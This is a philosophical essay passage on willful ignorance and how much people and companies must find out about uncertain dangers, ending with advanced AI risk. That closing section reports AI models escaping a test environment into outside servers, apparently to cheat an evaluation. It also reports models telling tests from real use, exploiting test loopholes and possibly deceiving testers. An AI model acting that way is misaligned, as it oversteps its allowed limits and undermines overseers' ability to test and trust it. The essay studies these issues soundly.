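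This affects how culpable such people are compared with those who do wrong knowingly. According to Kirfel and colleagues, some writers on law and morality hold that the two are equally culpable only if the ignorant person would have done the same thing with full knowledge. By that standard, the landlord is less culpable than an owner who reads the report and does nothing. One could reply that he is worse in another way, because he had a conscience and deliberately avoided having to act on it.

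Third, observers may conclude that the person was selfish or did not care enough about others to find out. Kirfel and Hannikainen asked people to predict how defendants would behave if they could divide money with somebody else. People expected unsuspecting defendants to share fairly and willfully ignorant ones to steal, though they thought knowing defendants were even more antisocial. Conversely, Kovacevic's team found that people hold someone less responsible for harm done in ignorance if that person had wanted to know.

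In the framework, people's conclusions about what someone would have done also affect how they judge that person's character. A bad impression of the person's character then leads them to disapprove and to suppose that the person wanted or intended the harm. Kirfel and colleagues say researchers still need to test these links and work out how they operate.

Arpaly and Harman, who tie blame to how much a person cares about others, might think observers are right to look for signs of indifference. The experiments cannot show whether they are right, because participants would give the same ratings if they were tracking something morally relevant or jumping to unfair conclusions about a stranger. The studies show what makes people blame someone more. A philosopher who thinks the landlord deserves as much blame as a knowing wrongdoer need not change her mind just because most people would blame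 him slightly less.

### Does staying ignorant pay?

Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber used a version of the hidden-payoff game to study whether willful ignorance deflects punishment, and Grossman and Hua report that ignorance can protect a dictator from blame. Kirfel and colleagues review other research in which people held those who caused harm in willful ignorance less responsible than those who did so knowingly. However, people sometimes punish the decision to remain ignorant as a wrong in itself.

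An executive determined to launch the fertilizer would therefore do better not to read the study. Going by the ratings in the first experiment, people would put his responsibility at about 7.9 instead of 9.4 even if they knew he had avoided the study, and at 6.2 if they thought nobody had told him about it. He would do better still not to launch a product that might kill wildlife, but then he would lose the profit. The way people ordinarily assign blame thus gives others a reason to stay ignorant, as does their tendency to criticise partial helpers more than bystanders.

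The prospect of being found out can change what people do. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which a third party might reveal the payoffs to the dictator or punish a selfish choice. This affected how many dictators stayed ignorant, even when exposure was uncertain. But in another experiment, people still avoided the information although a third party could give it to them.

Moral pressure might also backfire. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the meta-analysis team, notes that the experiments gave people a moral choice between their own gain and someone else's, which threatens their view of themselves as good. It suggests that putting less moral emphasis on a decision may make people more willing to learn about it. If this is right, insisting that learning about a problem brings heavy duties may lead some people to stop listening, even if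 the duties are real.

### From a dollar to a distant danger

Participants in these games risked a dollar, and a single click would have told them what they needed to know. Few real problems are like that, but there is some evidence from outside the laboratory. Kirfel and colleagues cite work by Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster, who found that willful ignorance about farming practices leads people to eat more meat from intensive farms, both in the laboratory and in real-world settings. The harm in this case is real, and people can repeat the choice at every meal. However, according to Grossman and Hua, a 2025 study by Bénédicte Droz and others found mixed results on whether eating meat makes people avoid information about its harms, and the results depended on details of the design.

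A subject like meat is also difficult to avoid altogether, because friends and newspapers bring it up. The review *Partial ignorance* proposes that people who cannot shut out inconvenient information limit how much of it they see, look for information that contradicts it, or interpret it in their own favour. An experiment that only recorded whether people clicked a button to get information would not detect this behaviour in someone who reads one article on factory farming and then three on how well farmers treat their cows.

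None of these studies examines a large danger that might arrive decades from now. The games give some reason to expect that people would be more likely to avoid information about such a danger, since they are more willing to stay ignorant when information is costly, when doing the right thing is expensive, and when their choice probably won't hurt anyone. But a greater possible harm might make people more willing to find out, and a game played for six dollars cannot show which effect would be stronger.

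Judging people who ignore such a danger would also be harder than judging Taylor. Participants in Kirfel's experiments always learned that a study had shown the harm to wildlife and that the harm had occurred. For a danger still decades away, there may be no such study to read, and the people who would have to judge may not have been born.

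## How much must a person find out about uncertain dangers?

The landlord had one envelope to open, but somebody who tried to learn about every danger they might help to prevent would have thousands, on dangers such as floods, epidemics, ageing dams and contaminated food, and more would arrive each day than they could read. In *The Obligation to Know*, Vanderheiden (2015) discusses a complaint that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1986, before the web existed. Moral philosophers like to ask what a man should do if he hears somebody drowning, but Dennett wrote that people now hear "a thousand cries for help" every day while they are trying to mind their own business.

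Nobody can answer all those cries, or even find out which are genuine. If people have a duty to inquire, it must stop somewhere.

### An evening for every problem

Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, shows how hard it is to say how much a person must find out. She takes a shopper called Samuel from the philosopher Gwen Bradford and imagines him buying potatoes from Bethal, in South Africa, in the 1950s. Farms there used prison labour in such brutal conditions that some workers died. Rising demand for the potatoes gave the authorities a reason to arrest more people under the apartheid pass laws. A shopper would have struggled to discover this before 1959, when a boycott made it widely known. Samuel therefore has a good excuse if he bought the potatoes in 1958, but a poor one if he bought them in 1960.

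Most philosophers agree that what people ought to know depends partly on what they could easily have found out. But anyone with an internet connection can now find a great many facts as easily as people could find the truth about Bethal in 1960. Not knowing any one of these facts seems inexcusable, because learning it might take only an evening, but learning them all would take more than a lifetime. Hartford thinks that any limit on how much people must find out would, if it were low enough to live with, also excuse people we rightly blame.

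Hartford considers several limits on the duty to find out and rejects them all. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but this limit excuses little, because almost everyone could read a little more than they do. Bradford would let other good things, such as running one's own life, outweigh the duty when the wrong is small. Hartford replies that people often can't tell how serious a wrong is until they have looked into it. A factory owner who never checks what his waste does to the neighbours is not excused by having been busy with his own life. If only more important moral duties could excuse people from finding out, hardly anyone would have time for their own interests.

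Perhaps people need only keep up with the news. That standard would leave no excuse for using plastic straws after a well-publicised boycott, but it might excuse someone who did not know how almond milk harms the environment. Hartford objects that stories often get attention because they are sensational, while suffering that continues year after year does not count as news.

Another possibility is that people have done their duty once they know enough in total, whatever the subject. Hartford imagines that Samuel is well informed about microplastics and the endangered leopard toad. She doubts that this would excuse him for the potatoes, and most people would agree with her.

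Her objection is strong when a person is contributing to the harm, as Samuel is, but weaker when they are not. Hartford says a comparison with charity is misleading here, because we ordinarily treat giving as optional, which we don't do with wrongs committed in ignorance. But learning about a danger one has no part in causing is more like giving. A woman who spends her spare evenings reading about flood defences and never reads about epidemics has not wronged anybody in the way Samuel has. It seems reasonable for her to limit the time she spends on such reading.

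A person who sets aside time to learn about dangers could still spend it badly. Hartford points out that a large donation to the Westminster Dog Show would not seem to excuse somebody from helping to relieve a famine, and that ranking everything worth knowing would itself be very demanding. Nobody could complete such a ranking, but a person doesn't need one to see that a cracked dam above a village deserves an evening of study more than a dog show does.

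### How much is at stake, and how good is the evidence?

Alexander Guerrero thinks that people owe more effort to find out the facts when more is at stake. In "Don't Know, Don't Kill" (2007), he argues that someone who doesn't know whether a creature matters morally should not kill it unless something important requires them to. A hunter who sees a bush move can follow this advice either by going to look or by lowering his gun. But holding back doesn't help against a danger that arises by itself, such as a dam that may burst even if its owner does nothing.

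People also cannot always tell what is at stake before they look. Guerrero imagines a man called Clint who has two switches for his kitchen light. One of them, through an obscure chain of causes, gives somebody in New York a heart attack. A life is at stake whenever Clint turns on the light, but nobody would expect him to investigate. The effort a person owes to investigating must therefore depend on what they have reason to think is at stake.

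That could excuse people too easily, since those who never look into anything have little reason to think that anything is at stake. Vanderheiden therefore asks people to make reasonable efforts to learn facts that may turn out to be relevant, particularly about harms they might contribute to. For example, he would expect people who prepare food to know about the dietary restrictions of religious minorities in their area, because they could break those restrictions by accident.

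In *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, Pongiglione (2021) proposes considering the quality of the information before asking how hard somebody tried to get it. Suppose that the inventor of Clint's switches recorded what they do in a notebook and locked it in a safe, or that Clint owns a manual for them in Japanese, which he cannot read. In both cases the information exists, but we would not blame Clint for lacking it. Pongiglione concludes that nobody has a duty to know what only an expert could fully understand and interpret.

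Freedman (2024) writes in *Knowing Better* that people who benefit from arrangements that harm others should know the relevant facts if these are "ordinarily and easily knowable". She says it takes about fifteen minutes online to learn that Black people make up nearly 13 per cent of the population of the United States but hold less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth. In her view, a white American who has never thought about this may be to blame for not knowing it.

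Uncertain dangers do not quite fit either rule. Nobody can look up whether a dam will fail next year, and only an engineer could interpret the measurements. A person without that training can still ask whether engineers have examined the dam and whether they are worried. This may take only a phone call, and the answer will help the person decide whether to ask for anything more.

### Jonas on power and foresight

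If people owe more effort when more is at stake, they owe more as they become able to do greater harm. The philosopher Hans Jonas drew this conclusion for whole societies in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). He argued that older moral codes dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future, where common sense was enough to foresee what an action would do. Modern technology can affect the whole planet and people not yet born, often irreversibly. People with such power are responsible for how they use it, and they cannot use it responsibly unless they know what its effects will be. They therefore have a duty to foresee those effects, and this duty grows with their power.

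Jonas thought people could never learn enough about the dangers of their actions, because their power to act grows faster than their ability to predict. He concluded that they must also recognise their ignorance and restrain themselves. Nobody has experienced the worst outcomes, so he recommended imagining them vividly enough to be afraid. When forecasts conflict, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad one. He reasoned that evolution can survive its mistakes because it takes small steps, whereas technology takes large steps, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence.

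Preferring the worse forecast is difficult because there is usually one for every option. A government considering nuclear power stations can imagine a meltdown if it builds them, and decades of smoke and a hotter planet if it burns coal instead. The precautionary principle is the policy of restricting risky activities before anyone has proved them harmful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strong versions of it on these grounds, since they forbid every option if every option is risky.

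Jonas could reply that his rule applies only to threats to humanity as a whole, and that few options pose such threats. People would still have to find out which ones do. But someone who will obey the worst forecast however unlikely it is has no reason to find out how likely it is, and estimating likelihood is a large part of foresight. Jonas's case for foresight doesn't depend on the rule, though, and people can decide how much foresight they need by asking what the knowledge would be worth.

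### Where does a duty to inquire come from?

Holly Smith's *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) considers two possible sources of a duty to inquire. The duty might stand on its own, but then it is hard to say what it would require. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) explains, a duty to question all of one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to be useful. The duty might instead derive from a person's other duties. For example, drivers should look behind the car before reversing because they have a duty not to run anybody over.

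Smith thinks that this second account fails for theories on which people's duties depend on their beliefs. In her example, a manager called Claire has to lay off either Max or Mina. It would be fairest to lay off whichever of them is less productive, but Claire doesn't know who that is. If she doesn't know, the next fairest choice is Max, the newer employee. On these theories, Claire will have a duty to lay off the less productive employee only if she investigates. Otherwise her duty will be to lay off Max, which she can do without investigating.

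Smith argues that people need not take on weightier duties just because they could. On this view, even if the duty to lay off the less productive employee is weightier, that doesn't mean the person deciding on the layoff should investigate. Suppose Kate asks Devon to feed her cat and Fred asks him to feed his goldfish, and both could easily find somebody else. Breaking a promise to feed the cat would be worse, but this gives Devon no reason to make that promise rather than the one to feed the goldfish.

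Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, replies that there is something regrettable about laying off Max in ignorance, because it is only second best, but nothing regrettable about choosing the goldfish. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, finds this too vague and offers a calculation. Claire has no settled belief about who is less productive, but she can be about 50 per cent confident that it is Max. The calculation assigns 0 to a fair choice and -1 to an unfair one. If she chooses now, the expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is about -0.5. If she first investigates with 99 per cent accuracy, it is about -0.01, so she ought to investigate.

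Lee-Stronach also mentions the simpler reply that an investigation reveals duties instead of creating them. Anyone who accepts Step 1 of the main argument, that a threat gives people reasons whether or not they know about it, can say something similar.

### What an inquiry is worth

We can use the same method for an uncertain danger. Suppose a council owns an old earth dam above a village, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the dam is failing. Strengthening it would cost 50, and would avert harm of 1,000 if the dam is failing but achieve nothing if it is sound. The units might be thousands of pounds, with an allowance for deaths and injuries. We can give leaving the dam alone a value of zero.

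If the council strengthens the dam without a survey, it averts an expected loss of 20 (2 per cent of 1,000) at a cost of 50. The expected value is -30, so it would do better to leave the dam alone. Suppose the council could learn for certain from a survey whether the dam is failing. It would then spend the 50 only if the dam was failing, for a net gain of 950. There is a 2 per cent chance of this, so the survey is worth 19.

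Real surveys make mistakes. Suppose this one detects 80 per cent of failing dams but also raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of sound ones. There is a 1.6 per cent chance that the dam is failing and the survey detects it, which would save 950, and a 9.8 per cent chance of a false alarm, which would waste 50. The expected saving is 15.2 and the expected waste is 4.9, so the survey is worth 10.3.

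The council could commission a second, independent survey and strengthen the dam only if both indicated danger. The two surveys together would be worth about 11.7, so the second would add only about 1.4. The council has found out enough when another survey would cost more than it would add.

The value of a survey also depends on how likely the danger was to begin with. In this table, the last two columns give what each survey adds to the best the council could do without it:

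| Chance the dam is failing | Strengthening without a survey | Added by a perfect survey | Added by the fallible survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | -49 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2% | -30 | 19 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 47.5 | 33.25 |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 0 |

If the chance that the dam is failing is 0.1 per cent, even a perfect survey is worth only 0.95. The fallible survey is worth nothing, because an alarm would raise that chance to only about 0.8 per cent, and strengthening the dam is not worthwhile below 5 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the fallible survey is again worth nothing, because the council should strengthen the dam whatever the result. Even a reassuring one would leave an 18 per cent chance of failure.

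So the council may have a duty to the villagers to survey the dam before it has any duty to strengthen it. The duty to survey weakens as the chance of danger falls, and also when danger becomes so likely that the council should act without waiting. The calculation does not show who should pay for the survey, but the council owns the dam, which is a good reason for it to pay.

The calculation assumes that the council will act on what it learns, that strengthening the dam will work, and that the survey itself does no harm. Smith observes that people often can and should put off a moral decision until they have better information, but waiting here assumes the dam will hold in the meantime. The calculation also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 20. A council especially anxious to avoid a disaster might strengthen the dam at once, and Lee-Stronach's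 approach allows for such attitudes to risk.

In practice, nobody would know that the chance was exactly 2 per cent, but Lee-Stronach's method can also handle a range. If engineers' estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent, they will disagree about whether to strengthen the dam immediately, but a perfect survey would add at least 9.5 on any of their estimates. People who disagree about how to respond to a danger may therefore still agree that someone should investigate it.

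Tiny chances of enormous harm are more difficult. If the harm were a billion instead of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of it would make strengthening the dam worth 950 without any survey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the worry, which arises for many kinds of moral theory, that such remote possibilities will implausibly dominate moral decisions. With numbers like these, following the calculation leads to much the same choices as following Jonas's rule. A partial answer is to check where the one-in-a-million estimate came from, because people can seldom tell such a chance from one in a billion, and at one in a billion strengthening the dam would be worth -49.

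### Who has to look?

If two hundred households live below the dam, they do not each need a survey, because once one household has a perfect answer, it can tell the others. But a survey may cost more than any one household should have to pay, and each may not know that the others are worried too.

Schwenkenbecher (2021) argues in *How We Fail to Know* that people's duties to find things out concern what others know as well as what they know themselves. She imagines a version of Singer's pond example in which it takes two people to save the drowning child. If one of them did nothing because she thought the other had not noticed the child, we would not accept this as an excuse. She should have checked that he had noticed and worked out with him what to do.

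In larger groups, people often misread one another's silence. Everybody in the village may have seen a damp patch on the dam and concluded from the lack of complaints that it is nothing to worry about. Schwenkenbecher cites research by the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim, who found that students concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought that most of their fellow students did not share their opinion, and more willing once they had seen accurate figures. Asking neighbours about the damp patch may therefore do more good than spending the same amount of time reading about dams.

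Schwenkenbecher also argues that if groups can have moral duties, they can have duties to find things out together. This is easiest to accept for organised groups such as governments and companies. Vanderheiden thinks that states have a much stronger duty to inquire than citizens do, because they employ scientists and have far more power to act on the results. He discusses the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, published in 1990. Governments had commissioned it, so they could not claim ignorance afterwards, but it would be odd to blame an ordinary person for not reading it that year.

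Ignorance may sometimes excuse a group, as it can a person. Brown's *Group excuse from blameless ignorance* gives the example of a government that says it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. Vanderheiden reports an argument from the economist Talbot Page for being strict with some groups. If chemical companies have to pay for harm only when they could have known about it, they have an incentive to do shoddy research. Page would therefore make them pay whether or not they could have known.

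It is less clear whether a loose collection of people, such as the villagers or Virginia Held's bystanders at the collapsed building, can have a duty together. The philosopher Michael Doan, whom Schwenkenbecher discusses, argues that writers such as Held excuse groups too easily when no solution is obvious. He thinks people usually find solutions by inquiring together, so lacking one is a poor reason not to start inquiring. This seems right for unsolved problems, though in practice someone has to bring the group together first.

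Most villagers will do their share by relying on experts. This is reasonable if they have good grounds to believe that competent engineers with nothing to gain from a reassuring answer have examined the dam, and if it is somebody's job to act on the findings. If the villagers learn that the council has ignored two warnings, they can no longer leave the matter to the council. They still don't need to learn to survey dams, but they could write to a newspaper or hire their own engineer.

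Hartford doubts that states lift much of the burden from individuals, because many states neglect their duties or cause harm themselves, and citizens then have to keep watch on them too. Citizens do need to keep watch, but monitoring an inquiry is much less work than carrying it out. For example, a citizen can learn something useful by checking once a year that inspectors are still visiting the dams, without reading any measurements.

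### Good reasons for not knowing

Sometimes people are right to remain ignorant, for example to avoid bias. Ethics Unwrapped's *deliberate ignorance and moral wiggle room* mentions professors who hide students' names while marking exams, employers who avoid learning a candidate's race or gender, and scientists who run double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug.

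Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, who edited *Deliberate Ignorance* (2020), have collected many other motives for not wanting to know, including the wish to avoid painful news. For example, the child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease with no cure, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show who will develop the disease, but most people at risk choose not to take it. They would have to live with a positive result for years and could do nothing to prevent the disease.

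The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in "Willfully Blind for Good Reason" (2009), defends people who stay ignorant in the course of their work. One is a defence lawyer who suspects his client will lie in court. Lawyers may not present testimony they know to be false, so if he investigated, he might have to stop the client from telling his story. Another is a doctor who suspects a patient is exaggerating her pain to obtain drugs. If doctors investigated every such suspicion, they would fail patients who really are in pain. Hellman concludes that whether choosing ignorance is wrong depends on the person's reasons.

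Other information is dangerous to spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody to cause it, an "information hazard". In 2011, scientists altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details that might help somebody make a weapon, though it later approved revised papers and the journals published them. People who want to prepare for a pandemic do not usually need to know which mutations the scientists used, but it is much harder to justify hiding from them that such a virus is possible.

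Distress can also be a good reason not to find out more if it would stop a person from functioning. Suppose a woman with severe anxiety reads about epidemics until she can no longer sleep or look after her son. Reading more would harm them both and would not help her prepare. Ordinary discomfort is not a good enough reason, because nearly everyone who avoids bad news could claim it, including the landlord.

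Two questions help separate these people from shirkers. Would they still choose not to know if acting on what they learned would be no burden? And can the information still reach someone who would act on it?

The professor would still want to mark the exams anonymously, and the university keeps a list of the names. The doctors in a drug trial can stay ignorant because an independent committee sees the results and can stop the trial if patients are being harmed. The defence lawyer is a harder case, since he is avoiding a duty. But he does it for his client's sake and would do the same even if the duty were no trouble to him, and the prosecutor can still challenge the client's story.

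A woman at risk of Huntington's disease can easily justify not getting tested if her choice affects only herself. If she wants children, the result matters to them too. She can still protect them without learning whether she carries the gene, because some clinics will test her embryos and implant only unaffected ones without telling her the results. Similarly, a woman with anxiety can ask her brother to follow the news for her and tell her if she needs to do anything.

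The landlord fails both questions. He would have opened the envelope if somebody else had been paying for the rewiring, and nobody else was going to read the copy in his drawer. Terry, who unfollowed the singer, also fails the first question, because he was afraid of what her posts might require him to give up.

People can easily deceive themselves about the first question, but the second is easier to check, and it matters more to anyone in danger.

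## Does the duty to find out extend to long-term risks from advanced AI?

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everybody. Those who think it could say that companies may build systems far more capable than people and then lose control of them. They call this an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The problem is unsolved because nobody knows how to make sure such a system does what people want.

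The council had an old earth dam it could survey, and the landlord's lights were already flickering. But an AI system that could overpower humanity does not exist yet and may never exist. A sceptic might therefore say that people who decline to read about it are no more to blame than people who decline to read about an invasion from Mars.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann carefully defended this kind of scepticism in *If and Then* (2007), which is mainly about nanotechnology. Some people expected nanotechnology to make humans immortal or let machines read their thoughts. Nordmann noticed that ethical arguments about such things often begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, by which point readers have stopped asking whether the technology will ever arrive.

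If scientists could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this, but he complains that the hypothetical soon turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Graphs of rapid progress make the "if" easier to forget. In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that if progress continued at this pace, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so the increase could not be extrapolated in this way.

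Nordmann made a similar complaint about AI. Nick Bostrom had argued that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this meant taking a possibility seriously merely because nobody could rule it out, whereas people who warned about global warming had to produce evidence first.

Nordmann thinks this matters because ethical concern is scarce. While ethicists discussed thought-reading machines, few paid attention to doctors who were already using deep brain stimulation to change patients' moods. By the same reasoning, someone who spends an evening reading about extinction has less time for existing problems, such as a dam that has already cracked.

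The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that what is at stake in a scenario matters more than how speculative it is. If ethicists discussed only what was already happening or likely to happen, scientists would have to develop new technologies without ethical guidance. An unlikely outcome can also be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds, with computing mainly in mind, that speculation can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

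Roache is right that a low probability does not settle the matter. But people can imagine any number of terrible and unlikely events, and her reply does not help them choose which ones to read about.

Nordmann himself accepts that some extrapolations are reasonable, and says one can recognise them by, for example, whether they "underwrite currently funded research". Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, now passes this test. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders explicitly set out to create it, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI followed, each founded partly out of distrust of an earlier company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

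This does not show that the companies will succeed, still less that success would kill anyone. But people can ask what the companies are trying to build, and whether they should build it, without believing any particular forecast. Nordmann recommends this kind of question. Advanced AI also differs from a Martian invasion because companies are spending billions of dollars to bring it about.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

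Many critics of AI share Nordmann's worry about scarce attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about the danger sounded more like religion than research. The dispute can be bitter. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing. After he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, he said he had learned that the two communities "despise each other".

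AI's present harms are serious. In November 2026, a panel of researchers convened by Stanford University published the third report in a series called AI100. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the report cites FBI figures putting American losses from internet crime at nearly $21 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent in a year, and attributes much of the increase to AI. Fake intimate images made without the subject's consent increased by 1,600 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

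In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether hearing about extinction risk from AI makes people care less about its immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

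The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how these headlines affected ratings of the immediate harms, compared with the control group. The second column of figures comes from the third experiment, which repeated the earlier measurements with 4,800 new participants.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
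|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, was clearly statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several effects. It is an increase, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The fall of 0.42 supports the critics' view and only just missed significance, but did not recur in the larger experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

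This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not stop ordinary readers worrying about fraud or biased software. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The experiments did not measure whether extinction displaces other harms there. If it does, that would be a reason to limit the time people spend on it, as they must for every other problem.

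Some critics add that the warnings benefit AI companies, because saying a product might end the world also makes it seem very powerful. There are grounds for suspicion. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and often warns about AI, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. But an electrician who recommends rewiring may also hope to be paid for the work, and a landlord who suspects the electrician's motives should get a second opinion rather than ignore the report.

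### How speculative were the risks by the end of 2026?

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the closest thing to a second opinion. Over 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition or advised on it. Bengio and colleagues say that some risks from AI have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. They think that before 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

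Estimates of the danger vary just as widely. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of catastrophe was between 10 and 25 per cent, and Häggström also thinks it is well above 10 per cent. Infobae reports that 56 per cent of AI experts told the Pew Research Center that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. An expert can hold that view and still see a small chance that AI will do something terrible.

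No one has a record of successful predictions about human extinction, so these percentages reflect little more than how worried people are. But the council's dam was worth surveying when the chance of failure was 2 per cent. A danger to everyone alive would be worth investigating even if the estimates were far below 5 per cent, provided that investigating it could improve the decision.

Other experts think the fears rest on a mistake about the technology. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work that modern AI depends on, argues that the large language models behind chatbots will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, they learn mostly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that even animals have. If he is right, extrapolating from better chatbots to superintelligence repeats the mistake that Nordmann found in the workshop's minutes.

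LeCun's objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a graph. It is less reassuring about what companies might build by other methods, or about damage from systems that are very capable at some tasks and poor at others. How people come to agree with him also matters. LeCun has spent his career studying the question, but someone who adopts his conclusion to avoid reading anything else is more like Terry, who unfollowed the singer.

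Two companies disclosed incidents in July 2026 that bear on the dispute. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to, Infobae reports. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside systems in incidents dating back to April.

Neither incident came close to ending the world, and OpenAI's models were apparently trying to cheat in an evaluation. But AI systems have now gone beyond the limits their developers set. As Lucy Smith (2026) puts it in the summary *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the AI100 panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The incidents do not prove that a disaster will follow, but they are a reason to investigate, just as the flickering lights were a reason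 for the landlord to open the envelope.

### What must a company find out?

Nearly all the grounds for a duty that Collins lists apply to a company deciding whether to test a new model before releasing it. The company made the model, will profit from it and is often the only one able to examine it. Its duty to investigate is therefore much greater than that of a villager living below a dam that somebody else built.

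But testing an AI model differs from surveying a dam, in part because a good result may be weak evidence of safety. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Häggström adds that no finite number of tests can cover everything users will try, and that people kept discovering new capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-4 for months after its release. He also considers the method circular, because test results are useful only if the model is not deceiving its testers, and the company would need trustworthy results to know that.

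This last point is a little too strong. Investigators can learn from witnesses who may be lying by comparing their answers with other evidence. A company can similarly examine a model's records and internal workings, or test the model without giving it any sign that it is being tested. Still, the council's fallible survey was valuable only because the council had some idea how often the survey was wrong. A company that does not know how often its tests miss a danger cannot tell how much a good result should reassure it.

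Testing can also do harm, as the incident at Hugging Face showed. So before a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, it has to find out whether it can contain the model during the test.

A company that takes inquiry seriously has to decide in advance what it will do if the tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. It is debatable whether the safeguards were good enough, but the companies at least did not assume the models were safe just because no one had proved them dangerous.

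If a company does not look, what exactly has it done wrong? Courts have long struggled to say what a corporation knows, since the knowledge may be scattered among thousands of employees and databases. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring it by how quickly and reliably the company could find something out. Each method of answering a question gets a score:

score = (1 - error rate) ÷ (1 + time needed ÷ reference time)

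The reference time depends on the context. The company's score for the question is the best score that any of its available methods achieves.

Suppose a company could check in one hour whether one of its AI agents, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, had connected to outside machines. If the check is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reference time is four hours, the score is 0.95 ÷ 1.25, or 0.76. If a court had set the threshold at 0.7, a company that never ran the check would be treated as one that ought to have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

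Perrier then uses the measure to separate three faults:

- **Willful blindness:** The company is aware that something is probably wrong, has a quick and reliable way to confirm it, and deliberately avoids doing so. For example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transactions that suggest somebody is evading sanctions, and a manager tells staff not to search for them until the next scheduled audit.
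- **Recklessness:** The company relies on a method despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. For example, a maker of self-driving cars sends them out in snow, though it validated their vision system only in sunshine and simulations of winter show a high error rate.
- **Negligence:** The company never builds the means to find out. For example, the developer of a medical AI trained mostly on one group of patients has no way of checking how well it works for others.

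These distinctions suggest that willful blindness is the wrong charge for the largest AI risks. A company can usually check its records to see whether an agent left a test environment, so a manager who suspects that it did and forbids anyone to look is willfully blind. But the company has no quick and reliable way to check whether a more advanced model would one day escape human control. It would score low on that question however hard it tried, so on Perrier's measure it could hardly be said to have avoided an answer. If it releases the model anyway, knowing that its tests cannot detect the danger, the better charge is recklessness.

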